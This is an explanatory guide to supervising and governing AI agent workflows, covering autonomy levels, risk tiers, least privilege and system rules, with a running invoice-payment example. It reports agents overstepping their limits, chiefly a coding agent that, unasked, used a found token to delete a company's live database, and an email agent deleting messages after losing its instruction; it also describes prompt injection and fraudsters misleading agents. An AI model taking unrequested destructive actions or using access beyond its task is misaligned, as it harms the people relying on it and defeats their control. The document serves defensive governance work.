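# Designing, supervising and governing AI agent workflows in organisations

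## What an agent workflow is and how people supervise it

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, chooses actions and carries them out with software tools. Besides answering questions with text as a chatbot does, an agent can search a database, change a record, run code or send a message, then use the result to choose its next action. An agent workflow is a task of several steps in which one or more agents decide or carry out some of the steps. Organisations use such workflows to process invoices, repair software, answer customers and draft reports. Someone in the organisation has to decide how much the agents may do alone and who is responsible for what they do.

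The word "agent" has no agreed definition, and programmers used it for rule-driven software long before language models existed. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for companies that deploy agents, gives their common features as some independence in planning, deciding and acting over several steps towards a goal that a user has set.

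### An example: paying a supplier

Take an invented manufacturing company that uses an agent to handle the invoices its suppliers send. For each invoice, the work runs as follows:

1. The agent reads the invoice, which arrives by email.
2. It matches the invoice to a purchase order in the company's records.
3. It checks the supplier's record, which holds the supplier's name, address and bank account.
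4. If the supplier has asked for it, the agent changes the bank details in that record.
5. It schedules the payment.
6. It writes to the supplier to say when the money will arrive.

Steps 1 to 3 only read information. Steps 4 to 6 change something, and some of those changes are easier to undo than others. Staff can cancel a scheduled payment until the money leaves, but they can't unsend an email. The change of bank details is probably the most dangerous step, although it looks like the most harmless clerical task, because the request comes from outside the company and a fraudster may have written it.

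### The parts of an agent

The central component is the language model, which by itself only produces text. The developer writes instructions in ordinary language that define the model's job and what it must not do. Memory holds information from earlier steps or sessions, such as a note that one supplier always bills in two parts. Tools are functions that the surrounding program can run for the model. In the invoice workflow, they can search purchase orders, edit a supplier record, request a payment or send an email. IMDA adds protocols, which are standard ways for agents to communicate with tools and with each other. It also adds two safety components, which are controls, such as access limits and human approvals, and a log of what the agent did.

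These parts work in a loop. The program sends the model its instructions, the text of the invoice and a list of the available tools. The model replies with a request to run one of them, such as a search for the order number on the invoice. The program checks that the agent has permission, runs the search and adds the result to the text the model receives on the next turn. If the order shows a lower price than the invoice, the model may ask for the delivery note or for earlier emails from the supplier. The loop continues until the model reports that the task is finished or the program reaches a limit on steps or time. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes the same cycle in longer tasks as planning, tool use, observation, validation and repair, and cites a run of OpenAI's Codex coding agent that lasted 25 hours.

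Engineers call the program around the model the harness, and much of an agent's reliability depends on it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes three weaknesses that the harness has to make up for. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so it loses track of long tasks unless the harness stores and retrieves what matters. It tends to work out familiar procedures afresh each time, with varying results, unless the harness supplies written ones. Its calls to other software are prone to fail unless the harness enforces a fixed format. The paper gives the example of a coding agent that has to add a feature to a large body of software, test it and submit it for review. The task is much easier for the same model when the harness provides stored project notes, written conventions and checked tool calls. Two agents built on the same model can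 therefore behave quite differently, and a change to the harness deserves as much of a supervisor's attention as a change of model.

### Scripts, fixed workflows and agents that plan

The company could also automate its invoices with a fixed script, in which a programmer writes every rule in advance. The script schedules the payment if the order number exists and the amounts agree, and otherwise puts the invoice in a tray for a clerk. It does the same thing every time, and it fails on an invoice whose layout the programmer did not foresee.

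A fixed workflow with model steps runs in the order the programmer set, but a language model carries out some of the steps. The model can read an invoice in any layout and judge whether "steel brackets, 40 mm" on the invoice is the same item as "bracket, type B" on the order. It cannot skip the check of the supplier's record, because the program always runs that check before it schedules a payment.

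An agent that plans its own steps receives a goal, such as "pay the valid invoices", and a set of tools, then works out the sequence itself. If an invoice lacks an order number, the agent can search old emails for it or write to the supplier and ask. The same freedom means it can mishandle an ordinary invoice, for example by deciding that the supplier's record needs no checking today. Luo and Leon-Garcia contrast agents with ordinary software, whose normal behaviour is largely bounded by explicit code. An agent's possible actions depend on context and include rare cases that are hard to list beforehand.

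Most of the systems that researchers have studied closely are nearer to the fixed workflow. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed the teams behind 20 agent systems with real users and found that 16 followed a sequence of tasks set by the developers. One of these, which prepares insurance approval requests for clinicians, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The agent has some choice in how it does each task, but it can't change their order. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore without such constraints, and it did so in an isolated test environment with strict automated checks on the agent's output.

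Pan and colleagues also surveyed practitioners and found that 68% of the deployed systems ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five. The interviewed teams said they had chosen these limits deliberately, giving up some capability for control. Many respondents came through the researchers' own professional networks, and the data come from April to November 2025, when the teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. Step counts have probably risen since then, but the teams' reason for limiting them, that they could not otherwise make their systems reliable enough, may well continue to apply.

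### Arrangements of several agents

A workflow can also divide its work among agents. IMDA describes three simple patterns. In a sequential arrangement, each agent passes its output to the next. For example, one reads an invoice, another matches it to the order and another prepares the payment. In a supervisor arrangement, one agent coordinates the others and calls on specialists when needed, much as it would call a tool. In a swarm, agents work at the same time and decide when to hand tasks to each other. The sequential pattern suits a step-by-step procedure such as invoice payment, while a swarm is more useful for an open-ended search in which several lines of enquiry may produce results.

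Dividing the work helps with control because the company can give each agent separate permissions. For example, the agent that reads emails from strangers need not be the one that can edit bank details. But dividing the work also creates more interactions that can go wrong. IMDA gives the example of a customer support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. Each agent does its own job properly, and testing either one alone would not reveal the conflict.

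### Action-space and autonomy

Two properties of an agent matter most to whoever supervises it. Its action-space is everything it can do with its tools and permissions. Its autonomy is how much it decides for itself between human decisions. An organisation can change one without much changing the other, although people often conflate them in phrases like "a powerful agent".

IMDA shows this with four versions of a software engineering agent. The most restricted version can list the files in a directory but needs approval to open any of them, and it cannot edit files or reach the web. The second also cannot edit files or reach outside systems, but it can freely search and read files while diagnosing a fault, so it has a small action-space and high autonomy. The third can browse the web and modify files, but only with a person's approval at each step or according to a fixed procedure, so it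 has a large action-space and little autonomy. The fourth can browse the web, write code, test it and release it to users on its own.

The second and third versions need different kinds of care. The agent that only reads can waste hours on a wrong diagnosis and may come across confidential files, but it cannot break the software. The agent that edits under approval could break it at any step, and its safety depends on the person who approves its edits.

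Tools and permissions, not instructions, determine an agent's action-space. If the invoice agent's password allows it to change bank details, that change is within its action-space even if its instructions forbid it. Agents that operate a computer through the screen, clicking and typing as an employee would, have a very large action-space because they can do nearly everything a person could do at the same computer. An agent's autonomy depends on how detailed its instructions are and how often a person steps in.

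### Four levels of human involvement

IMDA sorts that human involvement into four levels. The right-hand column below applies them to the invoice workflow.

| Level | What the person does | In the invoice workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action | A clerk approves each search, each edit, each payment and each email |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment, and can pause the agent or take over at any time | The agent searches freely; the clerk approves every edit to a supplier record and every payment |
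| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps, such as deleting a database or paying above a set amount, and deals with failures | The clerk approves new bank details and large payments, and handles invoices that match no order |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing in advance, but may audit the actions afterwards | The clerk checks a selection of last week's payments |

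The two middle levels overlap, since each company has to decide which steps are "significant" and which are "critical". A company can also use different levels within one workflow, setting each step's level according to its risk. The bottom row is more clearly distinct because an audit finds a wrong payment only after the money has gone, whereas at the other levels the software can hold an action at an approval gate until a person has decided.

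The levels in the table describe when a person has the chance to intervene, so they are a partial guide to safety. Only tests of human reviewers can show how well people use that chance. A clerk who must approve every search will see hundreds of harmless requests for each one that matters, and may stop reading them. IMDA itself accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale.

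### Doing the work, supervising it and answering for it

A clerk who pays an invoice by hand does the task, checks it and usually takes the blame for a mistake. An agent workflow separates these roles. The agent does the task, and a reviewer supervises it by approving its actions, correcting them or auditing them later. The owner, a named person with authority over the workflow, is accountable for its results. In the invented company, the clerk is the reviewer and the head of accounts payable is the owner, who can change the agent's permissions or switch it off.

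IMDA describes how the accounting and consulting firm PwC has divided the roles in this way in Singapore. Three agents, working mainly in sequence, draft the research and analysis sections of internal reports. The employees who asked for a draft must check it for accuracy and completeness before anyone relies on it. A "use case owner" is accountable for seeing that staff use the system responsibly and that people oversee it properly. One team builds and monitors the system, and another advises on risk and controls. This means that one person answers for letting a bad paragraph through, and another for a bad decision to use the system for that kind of report at all.

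Supervising an agent workflow often takes more than a check at the end. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026) is a case study of an agent system called Zafin AIOS on two of a company's codebases. People had to steer, correct or guide the workflow an average of 2.9 times per request, with a median of 2. They had moved from doing the work to steering, clarifying and reviewing it. These results come from one company, and other kinds of work may need more or less intervention.

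The people accountable for decisions made with AI tend to be much more senior than the people who review the work. KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) surveyed 204 leaders of large US companies, of whom 32% said that the chief executive or a member of the executive committee was accountable for business decisions made with AI, and 34% named another top executive. These executives do not look at individual invoices, so they can answer for the workflow in a meaningful way only if someone below them has the time and authority to supervise it. The law may also place duties on the company itself, however it assigns accountability internally.

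### How common agent workflows are

Surveys from 2026 show that agents are spreading in large companies, but their estimates of how far differ. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people that the consulting firm McKinsey ran in May and June. Among respondents from organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. The share stayed at 22% for smaller organisations. The shares for individual functions were much lower. IT had the highest, at 12%, and manufacturing had 3%.

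In the KPMG survey, which covered only companies with revenue of $1 billion or more, 53% had deployed agents in the second quarter. The share coordinating several agents across workflows doubled in that quarter, from 9% to 18%. KPMG (2026) reported 62% for the third quarter, but this counts organisations that are "building, testing, or deploying" agents, so some may have none in production, where customers, staff or other systems depend on the output.

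Figures for the whole economy are lower, and they cover AI of every kind. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, 18% of American firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighting each firm by its number of employees raises the figure to 32%, because large firms use AI more. The Federal Reserve (2026) compares the 18% with another survey's employment-weighted estimate of 78% for about the same months. Weighting explains only part of that gap, and the rest presumably comes from differences in the surveys' respondents and questions. Any single adoption figure for agents therefore warrants caution.

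Adoption figures also don't show how much agents may do unsupervised. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In August, 56% of respondents either let agents make some changes to live systems with automated checks but no human review, or were preparing to do so within a year, down from 75% in July. A fall that large in one month may partly reflect differences in who responded.

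## Judging the risk of a workflow and setting how much the agent decides

An organisation that wants to set an agent's autonomy separately for each step of a workflow needs to assess the risk of each step.

### The steps of an assessment

Risk depends on how probable a failure is (likelihood) and how much harm it would do (impact). *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) follows the international standard ISO 31000 in separating three tasks. Identification means finding out what could happen, analysis means measuring likelihood and impact as far as possible, and evaluation means deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Engineers and clerks can supply evidence for identification and analysis, but evaluation is a judgement about how much harm the organisation is willing to risk.

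For an agent workflow, an assessment can run as follows:

1. List every action the agent can take with its tools and permissions, including those nobody expects it to use.
2. Describe how each action could go wrong, whether through the agent's own error or through someone's deception, and estimate how often that would happen.
3. Estimate the damage, including harm to customers and suppliers.
4. Find out whether the company can undo the action, how long it has to do so and what that would cost.
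5. Find out whether a person could realistically check the action with the time, information and expertise available.
6. Set the agent's autonomy for that action.

The answers to steps 4 and 5 largely determine the answer to step 6. If the company can easily undo an action, the agent can go ahead and a person can audit a sample later. If the action is hard to undo but a person can judge it beforehand, the software should hold it for approval. If nobody can undo the action or check it properly, the agent should not be able to take it.

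Whether a person can check an action depends partly on what the company gives them to work with. A clerk who sees only a new account number cannot tell whether the supplier asked for the change, but one who also has an old contract can find out in a few minutes by ringing the supplier on the number in it.

### What raises impact and likelihood

Version 1.5 of the Singapore framework, which IMDA published in May 2026, lists five factors that affect impact:

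- **The field of use.** An error in a financial transaction does more harm than an error in a summary of an internal meeting. The harm also grows with the number and importance of the business processes that rely on the agent.
- **Sensitive data.** An agent with access to personal or confidential information can leak it, and the risk is greater if the agent keeps a memory from one session to the next.
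- **Access to external systems.** An agent that sends data to other companies' systems can expose that data or disrupt those systems with too many requests.
- **Scope of actions.** The potential damage is greater if the agent can change data as well as read it, and it grows with the range of tools.
- **Reversibility.** An agent can easily reschedule a meeting, but a contract or sale is hard to reverse because it creates obligations.

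Five more factors affect likelihood:

- **Autonomy.** An agent that chooses every step is less predictable than one that follows a written procedure.
- **Task complexity.** Applying a subtle data-sharing policy to requests from outsiders leaves more room for error than picking out the action points from a meeting.
- **Exposure to external systems.** Web pages and incoming emails may contain prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker has planted for the model to follow.
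- **An outside provider.** A company can see and control less of an agent that a vendor supplies or runs.
- **System complexity.** Several agents that make decisions together or hand work to one another can produce behaviour that nobody predicted.

Contact with the outside world is on both lists because it can let attackers in and expose data. Stability Solutions, a company with 26 internal agents, told IMDA that it rated its first public-facing agent riskier because strangers could compromise it. It therefore has employees vet outside messages before the agent receives them.

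The framework gives no weights for these factors and no formula for combining them. They work best as points to consider in steps 2 and 3, and each company still has to make its own estimates.

### The Dayos tiers

Dayos, a Singapore company that sells agents for business software, supplied the framework's most detailed example of an assessment. It replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent that reads each employee's request, then resolves it or passes it to a person. Before launch, the company scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake by the agent would be, whether the action could be reversed, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It used the scores to place each type in one of three tiers, which IMDA describes as follows.

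| Tier | Share of tickets | Rating | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Low severity, fully reversible | Password resets, access requests, questions about status | Proposes a solution and adjusts it until the user agrees, with no engineer involved |
| 2 | 30% | Moderate severity, partly reversible | Updates to the chart of accounts, corrections to links between systems, failed connections | Investigates, writes a diagnosis and proposes a fix, which runs only after a qualified engineer approves it |
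| 3 | 10% | High severity, limited reversibility | Releases to live systems, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing; people do the work |

In Tier 1, the agent records how it classified each ticket and how confident it was, and a reviewer audits a cross-section of these records biweekly. Dayos says it may automate some Tier 3 actions later, once safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection have proven effective in practice.

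The method is simple enough for a small company to copy, but none of its three questions covers how likely the agent is to go wrong or how much an attacker would gain by misleading it. Leaving out likelihood is understandable for a new agent with no track record. The tiers also depend on fine distinctions between tasks. For example, an access request is in Tier 1 but can end in a change to someone's permissions, which is in Tier 3, and the published case does not explain where the boundary lies.

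A password reset is one of the Tier 1 tasks, but an incident at Meta shows that it can do serious harm in another setting. From about mid-April to early June 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to send a reset link to their own email address. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, reports that Meta notified at least 20,225 people. The attackers could read direct messages and see contact details and dates of birth. Meta could restore an account to its holder, but this did not undo the exposure of private information.

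Meta said that the AI tool had worked as intended and that separate code had failed to check the email address because of a bug. The incident is therefore better evidence about the danger of password resets than about the reliability of agents. Dayos's agent serves a company's own employees, so an impostor would probably find it harder to reach, and the Tier 1 rating may be right for it. A company that copied the rating for a public help desk would be making a serious mistake.

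The Dayos case is also a vendor's account of its own product, and Dayos (2026) advertised the product and its prices in a press release about its inclusion in the framework. In the framework, 60% of all tickets are in the fully automated tier, but Dayos (2026) reported in a June press release that the agent resolves 60% of Tier 1 tickets autonomously. If both figures are right, the agent closes only 36% of all tickets by itself. None of these accounts gives error rates for the tiers, so the case is good evidence of how a company can sort its actions but no evidence that the sorting prevents harm.

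### Limits at MSD and OCBC

The pharmaceutical company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, rates whole agents instead of single actions. It uses five levels of agency, based on an agent's actions and permissions, the data it can reach and how closely people oversee it. According to IMDA, agents at the lower levels go through a light approval process, those at the middle levels need an AI impact assessment, and those at the higher levels go to the company's software architects for review, with testing where appropriate. MSD considers monitoring insufficient for the highest levels. It is building software that enforces company policy while an agent runs, and wants this in place before it enables more autonomy.

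MSD also limits agents that come with purchased software to the vendor's own products by default. The vendor will have tested its agent on those products, but perhaps not with a customer's other systems.

Rating each agent as a whole is quicker for a company with many agents. But a single rating can hide a dangerous action among harmless ones, as it would for the invoice agent, which mostly reads documents but can also edit bank details.

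Bank of Singapore, a private bank that OCBC owns, keeps the risk down by giving its agents only preparatory work. The agents read documents such as tax submissions and dividend statements and draft a source-of-wealth memo, which explains how a customer came by their money. OCBC says each agent does a narrow task, such as extracting figures, drafting or checking. It also says the agents start only when a predefined workflow triggers them and have no authority over credit, risk or the acceptance of customers. Staff review the work after the agents have assessed the documents and again before anyone relies on the memo. These limits remove the agents' direct impact, but if the reviewer misses an error in a draft, it can still become the bank's error.

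MSD and OCBC, like Dayos, wrote about their own systems, and neither reports how many errors or losses its limits have prevented.

### Scoring the invoice workflow

Reversibility needs some care, because people often confuse it with approval. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, point out that whether anyone can undo an action is a property of the action itself, whoever authorised it. A payment is just as hard to recover when a director has approved it. They sort what an agent can do into five levels:

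1. reasoning about text that someone supplies
2. using safe internal tools
3. reading external sources
4. making changes that are cheap to undo, such as drafts and pending records
5. making changes that are costly to undo, such as payments and updates to authoritative records

They argue that the more autonomy an agent has, the lower its level should be, since people have fewer chances to correct it.

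The table below gives illustrative ratings for the six actions of the invented company's agent. A real company would base its ratings on its own records.

| Action | Likelihood of failure | Impact | Can the company undo it? | Can a person check it? | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | Medium, as layouts vary | Low | Yes | Yes, but not every one | Agent acts; clerk audits a sample |
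| Match it to an order | Medium, as descriptions differ | Low to medium | Yes, until the payment leaves | Yes, from documents on file | Agent acts; clerk handles unclear matches |
| Check the supplier's record | Low | Low to medium | Yes, by repeating the check before payment | Yes | Agent acts |
| Change bank details | Low for honest requests, high under attack | High | The record, yes; payments already made, often not | Yes, by contacting the supplier independently | Agent prepares the change; clerk confirms and approves it |
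| Schedule a payment | Low | Depends on the amount | Only until the money leaves | Yes, against the order and delivery note | Agent acts below a set amount; clerk approves the rest |
| Write to the supplier | Low to medium | Low to medium | No | Yes | Agent fills in a standard letter; clerk approves anything else |

Changing a supplier's bank details and matching an order are both small clerical edits, but they belong in different tiers. A wrong match affects one invoice, and the company's files already contain the evidence needed to correct it. False bank details affect every later payment to that supplier, and the company may not find out until the real supplier asks where its money is. On Safin and Balta's scale, changing a bank account number is level 5 because the number sits in an authoritative record that the payment system relies on, although an editable field might suggest level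 4. A proposed change waiting for approval would be level 4.

Wrong matches are accidents, so last month's rate is a fair guide to next month's. Fraud is less predictable, because a fraudster who finds a wording that works will use it again and may teach it to others. In the Instagram case, some criminals shared videos and instructions for the attack, according to SecurityWeek. A record of no losses so far is therefore weak evidence that the risk from deception is low.

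The payment row involves a compromise. IMDA includes payments among the irreversible actions that may need a person's approval, but it also describes setups that require approval only above a set amount. A company with thousands of small invoices will probably choose a threshold, and so accept that some small wrong payments will go out.

### Problems with risk scores

Many organisations put the ratings for likelihood and impact into a risk matrix, a grid in which each combination has a score or colour. Matrices are popular because they are easy to read, but they can rank risks in the wrong order.

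Suppose the company rates a likelihood below 1 in 1,000 as low and above 1 in 50 as high. It rates a loss below $500 as low and above $20,000 as high. Anything in between is medium. Low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, and the company multiplies the two ratings to get a score.

Suppose the agent makes a wrong match 12 times in 10,000, costing $600 each time. Likelihood and impact are both medium, so the score is 2 × 2 = 4. It accepts a false change of bank details 9 times in 10,000, costing $200,000 each time. The likelihood is low and the impact high, so the score is 1 × 3 = 3. The matrix ranks wrong matches as the greater risk, but the average loss is $0.72 per match (0.0012 × $600) and $180 per change of bank details (0.0009 × $200,000), which is 250 times as much.

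The broad categories also hide large differences. Any action with two medium ratings scores 4, although its average loss could be anywhere from $0.50 to $400.

The risk analyst Tony Cox set out both problems in a 2008 article. He also showed, as the blog Eight to Late (2009) explains, that a matrix can do worse than ranking risks at random when likely events tend to be mild and unlikely ones severe. That pattern is common, and the invoice workflow has it. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) collects further cases of illogical rankings, including one of Cox's about fuel leaks under a US military standard. Its authors are developing a quantitative tool as an alternative.

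Some practitioners defend risk matrices. Julian Talbot (2018) argues that they bring some consistency, draw attention to the highest risks and prompt discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. He accepts that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. Wolters Kluwer, which sells risk management software, views matrices less favourably. It recommends mapping how accidents could happen and which controls would prevent them, instead of debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4.

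The criticism applies most strongly to multiplied scores, because multiplication lets a low likelihood cancel out a severe impact. A company can avoid that by basing the tier on the worst answer, so that any action that could cause a large loss and is hard to undo goes in the top tier, however rare the failure seems. But more actions then need approval, which takes staff time and may make them less attentive.

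Where a company has real figures, it should use them instead of categories and count how often each action occurs. With 10,000 matches and 50 changes of bank details a month, the monthly losses in the example come to $7,200 from matches and $9,000 from changes of bank details. The totals are close, so improving the agent's matching may be worth nearly as much as preventing fraud. But the average loss per change of bank details is 250 times the loss per match, so a clerk should check every change but not every match.

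### Actions that are harmless alone

Scoring each action separately can miss harm that comes from a combination of actions. Suppose a fraudster emails the company to say that a supplier has changed banks. The agent reads the email, which is harmless, and updates the supplier's bank details, which it is allowed to do. It then pays a genuine invoice for the right amount to the account on file. The payment would pass every check limited to the payment itself, but the money would go to the fraudster.

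Amounts can combine in the same way. If payments above $10,000 need approval, two payments of $6,000 for one order will go through without it, whether or not anyone intended that.

*LatentRiskBench* (2026) tests agents on this problem in business workflows, where the same final action can comply with company policy or break it depending on earlier records, approvals and actions. The paper argues that existing tests mostly look for danger visible at a single point, such as an openly unsafe command. *AURA-Eval* (2026) similarly argues that whether an action is safe often depends on whom it affects, what it leads to and whether anyone can still intervene. A tier for "scheduling a payment" therefore applies only to payments in ordinary circumstances, and the assessment has to state what would make the circumstances unusual.

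No one can examine every possible sequence of actions, since an agent choosing among six actions at each of ten steps could follow about 60 million. It is more practical to start from a loss the company wants to prevent and work backwards. Doshi, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, propose doing this with System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method that looks for the causes of accidents in how the parts of a system interact. They would use it to find hazards in the whole workflow and turn the results into rules about where data may flow and in what order tools may run. Labels for each tool's capabilities, confidentiality and trustworthiness would let software enforce the rules.

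For the invoice agent, the loss is paying someone other than the supplier. Working backwards from that loss leads to a rule that a person must confirm any recent change to an account before a payment goes to it. Scoring the payment alone would not have produced that rule.

IMDA recommends a related technique called taint tracing, which maps how untrusted data could move through a system. In the invoice workflow, the map would show a path from a stranger's email to the supplier's record and then to the payment. It would also show a path from confidential price lists to the emails the agent sends.

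Systems of several agents also need this wider view. Reid and colleagues point out that agents built on similar models can share the same weaknesses. If one agent accepts a forged invoice, a second agent on the same model may well accept it too, so the company should not treat the two checks as independent when it estimates the likelihood of failure.

### When a fixed script is better

An assessment may show that a workflow should not use an agent. IMDA notes that ordinary software with fixed steps serves some uses better. A script is usually better when a programmer can write down the rule, the inputs arrive in a known format and a mistake would be serious. It gives the same result for the same input, so a test of it remains valid until someone changes the script or its inputs.

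An organisation can set how much the agent decides separately for each step of a workflow. The invented company needs a language model to read invoices and match them to orders, but a script can compare two totals, spot a repeated invoice number and apply a payment limit. If a script does these checks, the agent decides only where judgement is useful. The script will send more of the unusual cases to a clerk, but that may be better than making a wrong payment.

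Some agent software, in its standard form, is also unsuitable for certain work. IMDA advises against using the standard version of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, in systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions, because its makers launched it with limited security controls.

### Who may accept the remaining risk

Some risk remains after an organisation has chosen its tiers, restricted the agent's access and added approvals. IMDA calls this residual risk and leaves each organisation to decide whether it is tolerable. In the sample division of duties in IMDA's framework, senior leaders decide which uses of agents to permit, what data the agents may reach and how the organisation manages risk. Product teams build the agents, and security teams set basic protections and look for weaknesses.

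Senior leaders can sensibly set a limit on possible losses and let the owner of each workflow accept risks below it. The head of accounts payable could then accept an occasional wrong match, but the finance director might have to decide whether to accept the risk of losing $200,000 to a single false bank account. The engineers who built the agent and the vendor who sold it should supply evidence but not make the decision, because they have an interest in the launch and would not usually bear the loss.

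The decision should be recorded in writing, along with the estimates behind it and the events that would reopen it, such as a new tool, a different model or an incident. IMDA recommends a new assessment when monitoring reveals an anomaly or when a contract with an outside provider leaves gaps in security or data protection. If the agent is too new for anyone to estimate its failures, the owner has no sound basis for accepting the risk, so testing has to come first.

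A company can accept losses only on its own behalf. The supplier whose payment goes to a thief did not agree to bear that risk, and neither did the Instagram users whose messages strangers could read. An assessment that counts only the company's own losses will understate the risk of such actions.

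## Limiting what an agent can do, and stopping or undoing it

On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, which hosted the database, then published its own account.

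### The PocketOS incident

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane had given it a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for trying out changes. When it ran into a mismatch in login credentials, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit in which Railway stores a customer's data, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

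To do this, it needed a token, which works as a password for software. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in his Railway account. The agent sent a single request, and Railway's system deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The volume had the same name in staging and in production, according to *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), an IBM article based partly on an interview with Crane.

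Railway kept the volume's backups inside the volume, so they seemed to be gone too. The most recent other copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway restored the data on Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that it did so within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says the company also keeps disaster backups at another site. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reported that a three-month gap in the data remained, but Abdelwahab says the customer has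 all its data, and Crane also announced that Railway had recovered it. The Deep Dive also reported that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a public statement.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether a token's permissions could be narrowed. Crane says they could not. Abdelwahab lists tokens that work in only one workspace, project or environment, but admits that the page for creating them did not make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because those tokens restrict where the holder can act, while Crane wanted to restrict what the holder could do. A token for the live environment might still have allowed the agent to delete the live volume.

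A token that could only change domains would have prevented the deletion, and a delay would have made it reversible. Railway already held deletions made through its website for 48 hours, but the older route that the agent used had no delay. *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, an earlier post by Abdelwahab, had promoted the website's delay, and Railway has since added one to the older route. PocketOS could also have kept the token off a machine where the agent could read it, although Crane says he would never have stored it there had he known what it could do.

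### Instructions and system rules

The PocketOS agent had instructions against destructive actions. One, which it quoted afterwards, prohibited irreversible commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Read literally, that rule does not cover asking Railway to delete a volume. The agent's "confession" that it broke its rules is weak evidence of why it acted. As Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out, a model generates such text from its training data and the current conversation.

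An instruction in a prompt is text that the model receives alongside other input, such as emails and the results of earlier steps. It makes some replies more likely but does not guarantee that the model will follow it. A system rule is code that runs after the model requests an action and before the action happens. If the agent's access token does not permit deletion, a deletion request fails even if an attacker has manipulated the model into making it.

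An instruction can also drop out of the text an agent works from. Willison (2026) reports that Summer Yue asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the program had to condense the earlier conversation to make room. The condensed version left out her instruction, and the agent started deleting her emails.

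Such incidents show that instructions can fail but not how often, because people rarely write about agents that followed their instructions. Even a low failure rate matters when an agent acts thousands of times. If a model follows an instruction 99.9% of the time and the situation arises 5,000 times a year, the company can expect the model to fail to follow it about five times a year.

IMDA therefore recommends system rules over prompts, especially for higher-risk actions. It makes an exception for risks that are hard to define in advance, such as harmful content, where a model may recognise more cases than a fixed rule. System rules can also contain mistakes. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, a setting meant to restrict the agent to reading until the user approves its plan.

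### Least privilege

Least privilege is the rule that an agent gets only the access its task needs. IMDA gives the example of a coding assistant that already has the latest software documentation and so may not need to search the web. By the same rule, the agent that reads suppliers' emails should not also be able to edit bank details.

Tools can often do more than the task requires. For example, a payment tool might also let the agent add new payees. Safin and Balta recommend "tool fencing", in which the tool itself rejects any call outside set limits. These can restrict what the tool can access, such as one folder of purchase orders, or what values it accepts, such as payments only to accounts already on file.

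Least privilege usually fails because someone grants too much access at the start. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an imaginary company that gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction". An attacker breaks into a minor tool connected to the agent, then uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

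A real loss of this kind may have happened at a television production. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to the production server and deleted the finished season.

Giving an agent only the permissions it needs still leaves some risk, because it can misuse them. For example, an agent whose only tool schedules payments can still schedule the wrong one. Abdelwahab therefore goes too far in claiming that an agent cannot "go rogue" through Railway's newer connection for AI tools, since it offers only a predefined set of them.

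### Separate identities and expiring permissions

When an agent uses an employee's password, the company's records cannot show which of them acted. Railway had this problem with PocketOS because its system handled the agent's request as it would one from a person or a routine script. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity, which it can prove cryptographically, and linking that identity to a supervising agent, a person or a department. A central register should list every agent and its permissions, so the company can remove agents it no longer uses. The log should also record whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular person.

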